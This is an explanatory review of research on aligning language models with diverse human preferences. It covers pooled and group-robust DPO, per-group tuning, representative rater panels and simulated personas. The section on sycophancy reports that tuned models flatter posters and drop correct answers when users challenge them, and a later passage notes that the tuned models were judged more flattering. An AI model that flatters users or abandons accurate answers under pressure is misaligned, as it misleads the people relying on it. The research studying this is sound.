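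The experiment provides no results on race or sex. Berber and Oğuztüzün assigned each villager an ethnicity, and a table in their appendix gives the proportions, including 61.6% white, 12.4% Black and 6.0% Asian. But their main description of the villagers' demographics lists only gender, age, education and income, and neither ethnicity nor gender appears in any regression or chart. Their finding that several demographic factors made no difference therefore doesn't cover race or sex.

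### What the researchers' checks rule out

The judge might have given educated villagers higher scores just because their profiles included "doctoral degree". Berber and Oğuztüzün tested this by removing or randomising the profiles in the judge's prompt. Education still affected scores more for social problems than for financial ones, so the profile is an unlikely cause. But the judge's prompt still included each villager's chosen answer, which Llama had written from a prompt that included the villager's education. The remaining pattern probably comes from those answers. Llama's answers for educated personas may be a little closer to the tuned model's answers, whether or not educated people want such answers.

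The researchers also shuffled the education labels 1,000 times and repeated the regression. None of the shuffles produced a difference between social and financial problems as large as the original one, so the pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence in this dataset. However, Llama would also produce such a pattern if it consistently applied a stereotype to educated personas. Neither check shows whether the result would hold with other problems, another model or a second training run.

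### Why the problem mattered more than the person

The estimated gain from the regression is about 0.03 for financial problems and −0.05 for social ones. Villagers' characteristics change these figures by at most about 0.01. Tuning therefore made the model's answers to social problems match the villagers' preferences less well, and the villagers gained nothing on average across all ten problems.

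Social problems bothered the villagers slightly less to begin with, since higher ratings mean more bother and the coefficient for social problems is −0.145 in Berber and Oğuztüzün's table. But Berber and Oğuztüzün say these problems bothered the villagers more, and therefore describe the result for social problems as a compounding disadvantage.

The difference between the two types of problem is also less certain than its standard error of 0.001 suggests. With five thousand villagers, the gain on each problem is estimated precisely, but there are only five problems of each type, and other social problems might give a different result. If gains within a type typically vary by 0.05 from one problem to another, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, and a gap of 0.075 would only just be significant.

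Villagers' characteristics matter so little partly because the tuned model's input doesn't include them, so its answer to a given problem can't depend on the villager's age or education. One group can gain more than another only if its chosen answers are closer to the ones the model gives everyone. If Llama generated much the same preferences for all villagers, every group would gain about equally, however much real people's preferences differ.

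Everyone in the 10th Village has the same ten problems, but real groups may ask about different things. If social problems made up 70% of older users' questions and 30% of younger users', and the gain were 0.075 smaller on social problems than on others, older users would gain 0.03 less on average than younger users. That gap is nearly five times the education effect.

### What happens with real raters

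In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tuned models on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, then scored groups of raters separately. The score was the preference margin, the log-probability the model gives to a rater's chosen answer minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one. After ordinary DPO, education groups that had supplied few comparisons tended to have below-average margins in both datasets, which an average over all comparisons would not show.

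Pooled training could well produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each test used 425 comparisons, so a group that made 2% of them would supply about nine. These margins are also for the tuned model only, and small groups may already have had lower margins before tuning.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) looked at majority and minority opinions instead of demographic groups. It found that conflicting preferences made DPO skew towards the majority and that DPO did poorly at raising the margin on minority preferences.

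Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pooled DPO ranks answers by Borda count, an election rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters give answer A a reward 2 points higher than B, and 40% give B a reward 4 points higher than A. A wins about 54% of the comparisons, so DPO trains the model to favour A, even though B's average reward is 0.4 points higher. According to the paper, no method can recover average rewards from anonymous choices alone.

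Imai and colleagues tried to deal with differences in strength without using group labels. In ordinary DPO, the number $\beta$ sets how sharply a difference in reward affects a choice, and it is the same for every pair. Their method, MixDPO, learns a distribution of values instead:

$$L_{MixDPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\sigma(\beta \Delta)\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one's. A pair that the model gets badly wrong then has less influence than in ordinary DPO. For example, if $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, instead of always 0.1, a pair with $\Delta = -20$ has only about a quarter as much influence.

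On PRISM, MixDPO's margins were at least as high as ordinary DPO's in every group by age, gender, education and employment. Imai and colleagues didn't break the results down by race. A higher margin doesn't always mean a better match, because a model that already favours the chosen answer can raise its margin by becoming more confident. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, one model's win rate against its starting point was 51% with DPO and 60% or 62% with MixDPO, depending on the distribution. But on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, one version of MixDPO reduced the same model's win rate from 69% to 58%.

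MixDPO can't account for groups that want opposite things. Because $\beta$ is always positive, the method assumes that raters agree on which answer is better and differ only in how clearly they prefer it.

### Unequal results without pooled training

Adapting a model to each person doesn't guarantee equal benefits either. *Beyond a Global Norm* tested seven ways of doing this without retraining the model, with uneven results. The researchers estimated each PRISM participant's tolerance for toxic language from the toxicity of answers they had rated poorly. They then measured the gap in toxicity between the model's new answer and the participant's favourite answer. On average, the methods reduced this gap by 28–47%.

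Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt was the most effective method overall, and it worked especially well for white and mixed-race participants. Steering the model away from toxic words as it wrote did well for Asian and Hispanic participants. Another steering method worked best for people aged 18–24 and over 65, and less well for those aged 55–64. Rewriting participants' questions worsened the match for mixed-race participants. But the test used only 200 prompts, each run three times. If the prompts had the same racial make-up as PRISM, about nine came from mixed-race participants.

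Much of the improvement also had little to do with individual tastes. The researchers compared each person's results with those expected from randomly assigned tolerance profiles. The prompt-based methods were little better than random assignment at targeting the kinds of toxicity that each person disliked most. They mainly made answers less toxic for everyone, which helps a group only if its members wanted less toxic answers.

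A group can also be at a disadvantage before tuning begins if the reward model already favours other people's opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, seven reward models scored between 0.73 and 0.93 for how closely they matched PRISM participants as a whole, where 1 is a perfect match. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between the models' rankings of groups was 0.67 overall, 0.80 for age groups and 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The choice of reward model therefore matters much more for which ethnic groups are favoured than for which age or income groups are.

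These reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. But in the 10th Village, more educated villagers gained slightly more. Both results could be true, since the first is about how well models match people's opinions and the second is about what changed after tuning. Together, they give little reason to expect alignment always to favour more educated people. Most of the reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may favour different groups.

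As a remedy, the same study tested prompts that specified which group the reward model should represent. Three kinds of demographic prompt had little effect, and most reward models matched groups better without them.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Two methods from 2024 change the goal of training from the best average to the best result for the worst-off group. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group and then tune a single language model towards this goal:

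$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the untuned model. In each round, the method finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, then uses reinforcement learning to raise that score. Another group may have the lowest score in the next round.

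The method can find groups without demographic labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. The people in each group have similar tastes but may differ in age, sex and race, so protecting a group that likes short answers might not help older women. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate hidden groups, and cites work that collects three-way feedback instead.

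Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on their simulated groups. In one test, a model tuned with a single reward model and equal amounts of data from each group beat the untuned model 56% of the time for one group and 52% for the other. MaxMin-RLHF raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60%. But the test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups. People's choices show only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in group Y's model would leave its predictions unchanged, but could stop group Y from ever counting as the worst off. Developers need to put the groups on a common scale, for instance by measuring how much each group's reward rises from the untuned model's level.

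Small groups pose another problem, because a reward model trained only on their choices has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority nearly as well as the majority only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data. In PRISM, 8% of participants are Black and 7% are aged 65 or over.

Their alternative learns features of answers from everyone's choices, then learns separately how much each group values them. If all groups like correct answers, the majority's data helps the model recognise correctness for the minority too. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using two invented groups that both liked short reviews, although the minority cared more about a positive tone. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.69 with the new method and 0.59 with MaxMin-RLHF, compared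 with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences. On maths problems, the new method also did better when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%, so sharing features can hold back a group that has enough data of its own.

Training separate reward models can narrow the accuracy gap between groups while changing which group is worst served. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 56% of the choices of the group it served best and 40% of those of the group it served worst. Separate reward models for clusters of raters narrowed this gap from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the group that had been worst served now had the highest accuracy, at 73%, and the group that had been best served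 had the lowest, at 64%. With so few simulated raters in the test set, chance could explain the narrower gap, though probably not the large improvement for the two groups that started lowest.

### Group-robust training

Ramesh and colleagues' Group Robust Preference Optimization, also from 2024, applies the worst-off principle directly to DPO. As *FairPO* (2025) describes it, the method calculates each group's loss separately and gives more weight to groups with higher losses:

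$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_{DPO}(\theta; D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is group $g$'s preference pairs, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are positive and add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.9. A common rule multiplies each weight by $e$ raised to the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. One step gives weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. Training then concentrates on the second group until its loss falls or another group's loss overtakes it.

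In the earlier 80/20 example, where group X mostly wants A and group Y mostly wants B, a model trained on the pooled data predicts that A wins 78% of comparisons. Group-robust training brings the prediction to 50%, because a higher figure would increase group Y's loss and a lower one would increase group X's.

But the untuned model in that example already gave each answer half the time, so neither group gains anything. This still meets Berber and Oğuztüzün's standard of equal gains. Compared with a pooled model that always gives A, group Y avoids a 20-point loss and group X misses a 40-point gain. A model that gives both groups the same answers can do better for both only on questions where their preferences are compatible.

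Group-robust training may also keep giving more weight to a group because its members disagree with each other, even when the model can't serve them any better with a single answer. If they split evenly between two answers, the group's loss can't fall below 0.69, however well the model learns their preferences, while a group that splits 90–10 can reach 0.33. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss it could reach would avoid this problem.

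*TPO* (2026) extends the same worst-case idea to a three-level training problem, which is meant to make DPO more reliable on data unlike its training data.

### Matching raters to the population

Another remedy changes who supplies the preferences. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery and use quotas to make the group resemble the public. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then chose the lottery over panels of 145 PRISM raters meeting those quotas that made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

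They used this lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices. The "soft panel" method keeps everyone and weights each rater by their chance of selection:

$$L_{soft} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i L_i$$

Here $w_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of selection, $L_i$ is the average DPO loss on that rater's choices, and $k$ is the panel size, 145. Averaging within each rater stops people who made many choices from counting more. People aged 65 or over are about 7% of PRISM but 22% of US adults, so their average chance of selection is about one in three, compared with one in ten for the whole pool.

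The researchers evaluated the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The largest hard-panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 62% of the time, and the soft-panel model beat it 52% of the time.

The difference between these results is puzzling, because the soft-panel loss is exactly the average of the hard-panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness alone explained the improvement, the two methods should do about equally well on average. The researchers drew only one panel, and it may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model went through its much smaller dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. When they cut the hard-panel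 model's training by more than a third, it still ranked first. Training on 145 raters chosen at random, without quotas, would help show whether the quotas mattered.

The panel also matched the United States more in demographics than in experience, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the US and another 27 were in the UK. The quotas covered each attribute separately, so the panel could have the right number of women, Black people and older people without including any older Black women.

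The researchers didn't score the models separately by age, sex or race, so we don't know whether any group benefited more from the change. Representative sampling corrects underrepresentation in the data, but it doesn't protect groups that are a small part of the population. If group Y is 20% of the public, the result of the 80/20 example is the same even with a perfectly representative panel.

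## What happens when a model is trained on one group's preferences?

Tuning a separate model on each group's preferences keeps a majority from outvoting a smaller group, because each model's data contains only one group's choices. In two experiments with real people's judgements, models learned different things from different groups. Members of the groups did not compare the resulting models in either experiment.

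### Ratings from one pool of answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They took gender-related prompts from existing test sets on harm and bias, and had an uncensored open model answer them. For some answers, they gave the model an instruction, such as to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers, drawn at random from the 1,761 selected, on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

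Every group rated answers from the same pool, so different topics can't explain the gaps, though they could in PRISM. But each answer had only about three raters, so a given man and woman usually judged different answers.

The researchers fitted a regression that estimates each characteristic's effect while holding the others constant and allowing for strict and lenient individuals. They report its results as percentages, for example that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a fall in the odds of a higher rating, which is easy to mistake for a fall in the rating itself. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the odds would be 1, and multiplying them by 0.82 gives 45% of men. The same conversion for all seven statistically significant differences looks like this:

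| Group and comparison group | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, white | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black, white | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
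| Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The regressions tested 70 differences, so chance alone would produce three or four significant results. Three would clearly survive a strict correction for the number of tests: men's lower ratings of bias, Black participants' higher ratings of sensitivity, and the lower helpfulness ratings from people in their fifties. The age result is odd because people over 60 did not clearly differ from the youngest group. But only 46 people were over 60, so a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

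### How much do members of a group agree?

To measure agreement on toxicity within each group, Ali and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we'd expect if ratings had nothing to do with the answer. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to rate every answer.

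Alpha was 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for white raters and 0.44 for Black raters. Two women rating the same answer therefore disagreed 62% as much as they would have by chance. When trained staff classify texts, an alpha of at least 0.8 is usually wanted. We shouldn't expect that much agreement about toxicity, but the low figures mean that a model trained on "women's preferences" learns from women who often disagree with each other.

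The figure for Black raters is less certain than the others. The sample's 138 Black participants gave 690 toxicity ratings across a set of 1,761 answers. Alpha can be calculated only from answers that at least two of them rated, and there would have been only about 100 of those if answers were assigned at random.

### What the separate models learned

The researchers next tuned separate models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black people, using the same amount of data for each group in a pair. They trained with DPO, using the better-rated answer as the chosen one and the worse-rated answer as the rejected one. The gender comparison used toxicity ratings, while the politics and race comparisons used ratings of emotional awareness. They ran every comparison on seven open models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the tuned models' answers.

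Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings gave answers judged emotionally aware by GPT-4o-mini 4.9 percentage points more often than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. The rate was 4.6 points higher for models tuned on white raters' ratings than for those tuned on Black raters'. All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled results from the seven models.

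Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, yet the models tuned on Black participants' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. These results can both hold because DPO trains a model on which answer a rater scores higher, not on how high the scores are. Someone who gives two answers 3 and 5 produces the same preference pair as someone who gives them 2 and 4. So we can't use the regression to predict which way the tuned models should differ, because that depends on which answers each group scored higher.

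The result also depends on whose idea of emotional awareness the judge applies. Ali and colleagues checked the judge against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but that doesn't show that its ratings match any particular group's standards. To find out whether Black users are better served by the model tuned on Black raters' data, researchers would have to show them answers from both models and ask which they prefer.

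Using seven models makes it less likely that the differences come from a quirk of one model, but no more likely that they would hold for other raters, because all seven learned from the same people. If a few of the 138 Black participants had unusual tastes, those tastes would affect every model tuned on that group's data. The experiment had no control groups formed at random.

### Are technical choices more important than who rates?

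Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the ratings, and conclude that these choices had even stronger effects than demographics. On toxicity, that is mostly right:

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of agree/disagree | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

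The scale made only slightly more difference than the raters' gender. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered much more, but that may be partly because it changed the amount of data. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so keeping only the unanimous ones leaves about 260 of 1,761. A majority vote also reduces three ratings of an answer to one. Averaging does too, but it still reflects the outvoted rater's view, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

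The comparison looks different for emotional awareness, where the researchers didn't test the rating scale or the handling of disagreement. Tuning on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083, so the difference of 0.046 between models tuned on white and Black raters' data is relatively large. However, tuning on toxicity ratings alone raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.068, so much of the increase may reflect a general improvement in answers from models that had no prior safety training.

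### From a survey question to a preference pair

Zhao and colleagues used OpinionQA, which covers far more people but has no ratings of chatbot answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The 13 groups came from five characteristics: political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status.

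One survey question asks whether there is too much or too little emphasis on encouraging girls. Democrats most often answered "too little", and Republicans "about right". A language model first rewrote the question as a message a user might send to a chatbot, without listing the options or revealing the user's opinion. It then wrote short replies arguing for each option. A second check removed replies that hedged or refused to take a side.

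For the Democrats' model, the chosen reply argued "too little" and the rejected reply argued for any other option. For the Republicans' model, the chosen reply argued "about right". Each group got 30 such pairs per question. Zhao and colleagues trained only on questions where the groups being compared didn't all have the same most common answer, which left 939 of 1,065 questions for politics and 450 for gender. They kept another 265 questions for testing, including ones on which the groups agreed.

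This bases every pair on real people's answers, which personas can't do. But someone who thinks there is too little emphasis on encouraging girls may still want a chatbot to set out both sides, and the data can't show that preference because the researchers removed all the balanced replies. Some survey questions also ask about facts of people's lives rather than opinions, such as whether they have reduced their working hours to balance work and family. It's not obvious why someone who answers "Yes, I have" would want a chatbot to argue for that answer.

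### Every group gained, but not equally

Zhao and colleagues tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen replies and ignores the rejected ones. They also tried a short prompt describing the user's group instead of training.

After DPO, each group's model matched that group's most common answers better than the untuned model did. The average match rose from about 40% to 47%, compared with 45% for supervised fine-tuning and 41% for the prompt. The prompt was a weak baseline because it told the model who the user was but didn't ask it to adopt the user's views.

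The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened for all five characteristics. Averaged over the four models, the published scores give these gaps:

| Characteristic | Gap before, in points | Gap after DPO, in points | Best-matched group after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 5.6 | 11.7 | Democrats (53%) |
| Gender | 1.8 | 4.6 | Women (48%) |
| Education | 2.1 | 2.9 | Some college (48%) |
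| Income | 0.8 | 3.2 | Low income (49%) |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 4.2 | Never married (49%) |

Democrats started ahead and gained more. Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them. Zhao and colleagues consider it statistically clear that the gaps widened for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income.

The test checked whether groups gained different amounts, which doesn't always mean the gap between them widened. Women gained about 6 points more than men, but much of that offset men's original lead. The gap therefore grew by less than 3 points, and the test doesn't show whether that growth is more than chance.

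The comparison itself also widens the gaps somewhat. Before tuning, all the groups are scored on the same model's answers, and their most common answers often coincide, so their scores can't be far apart. After tuning, each group has its own model, and chance affects the result of each training run. If chance typically moved a group's average score by 1 point, the highest and lowest scores among three equally well-served groups would still differ by about 1.7 points. The education gap grew by only 0.8 points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the political result, which was far larger and appeared in all four models.

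Nobody knows why some groups gained more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Democrats may be easier to match because earlier tuning had moved these models towards left-leaning opinions. Gains may also depend on how much a group's members agree with each other or how far their answers are from the untuned model's. The researchers therefore don't treat unequal gains as proof of unfairness.

### Did each model learn its own group's views?

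Comparing a group's own model with models tuned for other groups gives the best evidence that the models learned something particular to each group. On test questions where two groups' most common answers differ, the untuned model picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After DPO, the group's own model picked it 40.6% of the time, while models tuned for other groups picked it 28.0% of the time.

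| Method | Group's own model | Another group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The difference was largest for politics, at about 27 points, and smallest for marital status, at about 7. For middle-income and previously married people it was only about 4 points, which could be chance. Even with DPO, a model trained on a group's preferences did not give that group's most common answer on about six in ten of these contested questions.

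Training a model on a population's data doesn't always make it represent that population better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored how faithfully models represented demographic subgroups before and after tuning on German data. The score rose in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and fell in 49.7%. Within Germany, it rose in only 18 of 48. Tuning on Mexican data gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues used a different score, so both results can be right. A model may learn a group's most common answers without representing the group more faithfully overall.

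### Sycophancy as a side effect

Tuning on one group's opinions can also change how a model treats users in general. Zhao and colleagues tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. In one test, the models replied to 200 Reddit posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong, and a language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how strongly it affirmed the poster. In another, the models answered 1,000 factual questions and then responded to a user who doubted the answer. None of the prompts mentioned the group a model had been tuned for.

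Three of the seven measures differed between groups by more than shuffled group labels would produce: affirming the author, losing accuracy when challenged, and switching from a correct answer to a wrong one. The differences were clearest between political groups. Averaged over the four models, those tuned for Democrats scored 2.93 for affirming the author, and those tuned for Republicans scored 2.66. When challenged, the models tuned for Democrats switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions, and those tuned for Republicans did so on 13%. Models tuned for women and men were much closer, scoring 2.82 and 2.76 for affirmation and switching to a wrong answer on 13% and 12% of questions.

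A single sycophancy score would obscure much of this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, the models trained on Democrats' preferences affirmed authors more warmly but were less likely to accept their account of a conflict.

Some of these changes may reflect opinions learned in training rather than increased flattery. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and later had a dispute with his supervisor about breaks. The reply from a model trained on Democrats' preferences supported him and blamed the employer, while the reply from a model trained on Republicans' preferences defended workplace rules. For both models, the training question most similar to this post was about reducing working hours, and the two groups had given opposite answers to it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate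 a judgement like this from flattery.

Other side effects did not depend on the group. Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 tuned models hedge less, by more than a point on the five-point scale. The replies the models learned to imitate all argued firmly for one side, whichever group the replies were for.

### The minority inside a group

In Zhao and colleagues' pairs, each group appears to have one opinion per question, because all 30 pairs on a question favour the group's most common answer, however narrow its lead. Group-specific training therefore repeats the problem of pooled training on a smaller scale. The researchers say that a model built this way "carries its plurality and not its range".

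*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats steering a model towards a group's typical answer and reproducing the group's full spread of answers as separate goals. *Group Distributional Preference Optimization*, the method proposed in *No Preference Left Behind*, aims at the spread. It splits a reply into two steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(y \mid b, x)\, p_\theta(b \mid x)$$

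The model first picks a belief about the question, with probabilities trained to match the group's real answers. It then writes a reply that expresses that belief. Preference training happens separately for each belief, so people who disagree no longer pull the same reply in opposite directions. In tests on opinions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, this method brought the answers of two small models closer to each country's spread of answers, while ordinary DPO moved them further away.

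A model that represents a group more accurately can match its individual members' views less often. If 60% of a group hold one view and 40% another, a model that always gives the majority view matches a random member 60% of the time. A model that gives each view in proportion matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The proportional model's accuracy about the group is a reason to use it for simulating a survey, but its lower match rate is a reason to be wary of using it as someone's assistant.

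A model can match the spread of a group's answers to each question and still miss how those answers are connected. For example, people who support one policy may tend to oppose another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) looks for such connections in 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It compares prompts that named a group with models trained on Reddit posts from forums for particular groups. The trained models came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but the prompts did slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, though neither did this well. The paper calculates these connections from the averages of ten groups, so they provide little evidence about how one person's opinions fit together.

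### Age, race and the use of separate models

Zhao and colleagues did not group people by age or race, although OpinionQA includes both. Age would have been a natural choice, because Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested represented the opinions of people aged 65 and over poorly. Ali and colleagues tuned models by race but not by age, because age had affected only the helpfulness ratings. Neither experiment shows what a model would learn from older people's preferences. Williams and colleagues tested a model trained on a forum for "old people", but it learned from posts rather than preferences, and the forum's definition of old includes anyone born in 1980 or earlier.

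Testing a model tuned only on one group's preferences would be worthwhile even if nobody planned to offer that group a separate chatbot. Suppose a model tuned on everyone's choices matches 58% of older people's choices. That figure alone doesn't show whether younger people's preferences are outweighing theirs. If a model tuned only on older people's choices reaches 66%, sharing a model lowers their match rate by 8 percentage points. If it also reaches 58%, with plenty of data, separating the groups won't help, and the low match rate may be due to disagreement among older people or a weakness in the tuning method.

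*PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's choices, then continues training a separate copy on each minority group's choices. It treats each copy's performance as the best possible for that group. Starting from the pooled model is sensible when a group has little data. But "best possible" is too strong, because a copy can learn the quirks of a few raters and do worse on new members of the group.

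Neither experiment addressed how a provider that wanted to offer separate models would serve people who belong to several groups. Ali and colleagues tuned separate models for conservatives, Black people and women, for example, but none specifically on the preferences of conservative Black women.

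## Do synthetic personas choose as the people they stand for?

The most direct test is to simulate particular people and compare the simulations' choices with theirs. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, whereas in the check on *PERSONA* both the people and GPT-4o were imitating a profile. As a group, the simulated participants ranked four chatbots in almost the same order as the real ones did, but they usually got an individual's favourite wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether simulated groups choose as real groups do.

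### What the returning raters preferred

The participants came back in September 2025, two years after giving their original ratings. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta had tuned it for general use.
- The pooled model was the same model after further DPO training on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The individual model trained on the same choices, but also learned a code for each participant, a set of ten vectors that goes in front of the participant's message.
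- The prompted model had no extra training. Its prompt gave the participant's demographics, such as age, gender and employment, and for about half the participants also a GPT-4o summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. About half the participants got a larger version of Llama.

The individual model's training loss combines two DPO losses:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{DPO}(u) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{DPO}(u_0)$$

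Here $L_{DPO}(u)$ is the loss when the model receives participant $u$'s code, $L_{DPO}(u_0)$ is the loss when it receives a generic code, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The second term lets the model serve people who have never rated anything.

Participants held four conversations: one about anything, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They sent the same opening message to all four models and picked the best answer. They then talked to each model before ranking and rating all four.

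People chose the individual model's opening answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the generic one and the individual model 5.8 points above it. Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the gain, and learning a separate code for each person added little. This may be because people share many preferences. They may also have returned to the topics they raised in 2023, which would let the pooled model adapt to their tastes without any information about who they were.

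Describing the participant in the prompt made the model's answers less likely to be the favourite, largely because it made them shorter. The prompted model's opening answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so being 44 characters shorter would multiply them by about 0.82, close to the 0.80 measured for the prompted model. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

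Prompts that contained only demographics had the lowest average rating, 52, compared with 59 for prompts with a summary and about 59 for the generic model. Prompting may work better with leading models, which are much larger than the ones tested.

People's preference for the tuned models doesn't only reflect better service. An LLM judge scored the two tuned models as more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated answers with those traits higher.

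### The same people, played by GPT-4o

GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics, self-description and written statement of what they wanted from a chatbot. In the easier version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. In the harder version, it talked to the models itself before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 rankings by 497 participants.

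To combine many rankings into one, Kirk and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. It gives each model a worth $w$ and treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = \frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C+w_D}\cdot\frac{w_C}{w_C+w_D}$$

They then compared the worths estimated from people's rankings with those estimated from the simulated rankings. For individuals, they counted how often the simulation named the right favourite and how many of the six possible pairs of models it put in the right order:

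| Source of the ranking | Correlation of worths with people's | Right favourite | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 56% |
| The person's own ratings | not applicable | 68.8% | 79% |
| Chance | not applicable | 25% | 50% |

Each correlation comes from only four models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The version that read people's conversations also ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the order of the top two. A simulation like this can help researchers drop a clearly worse method before they pay for a human test, but it can't determine which of two closely matched methods is better.

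The 68.8% compares two judgements that the same person made minutes apart, so it is a generous upper limit for the simulations. A more revealing baseline is to guess the individual model every time, without knowing anything about the person. The published odds imply that people ranked that model first in about a third of cases, so this would have done about as well as the simulation that held its own conversations. The other simulation did better, but it had read the person's replies to each model, which may contain clues such as irritation or thanks.

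### Why averages can be right when individuals are wrong

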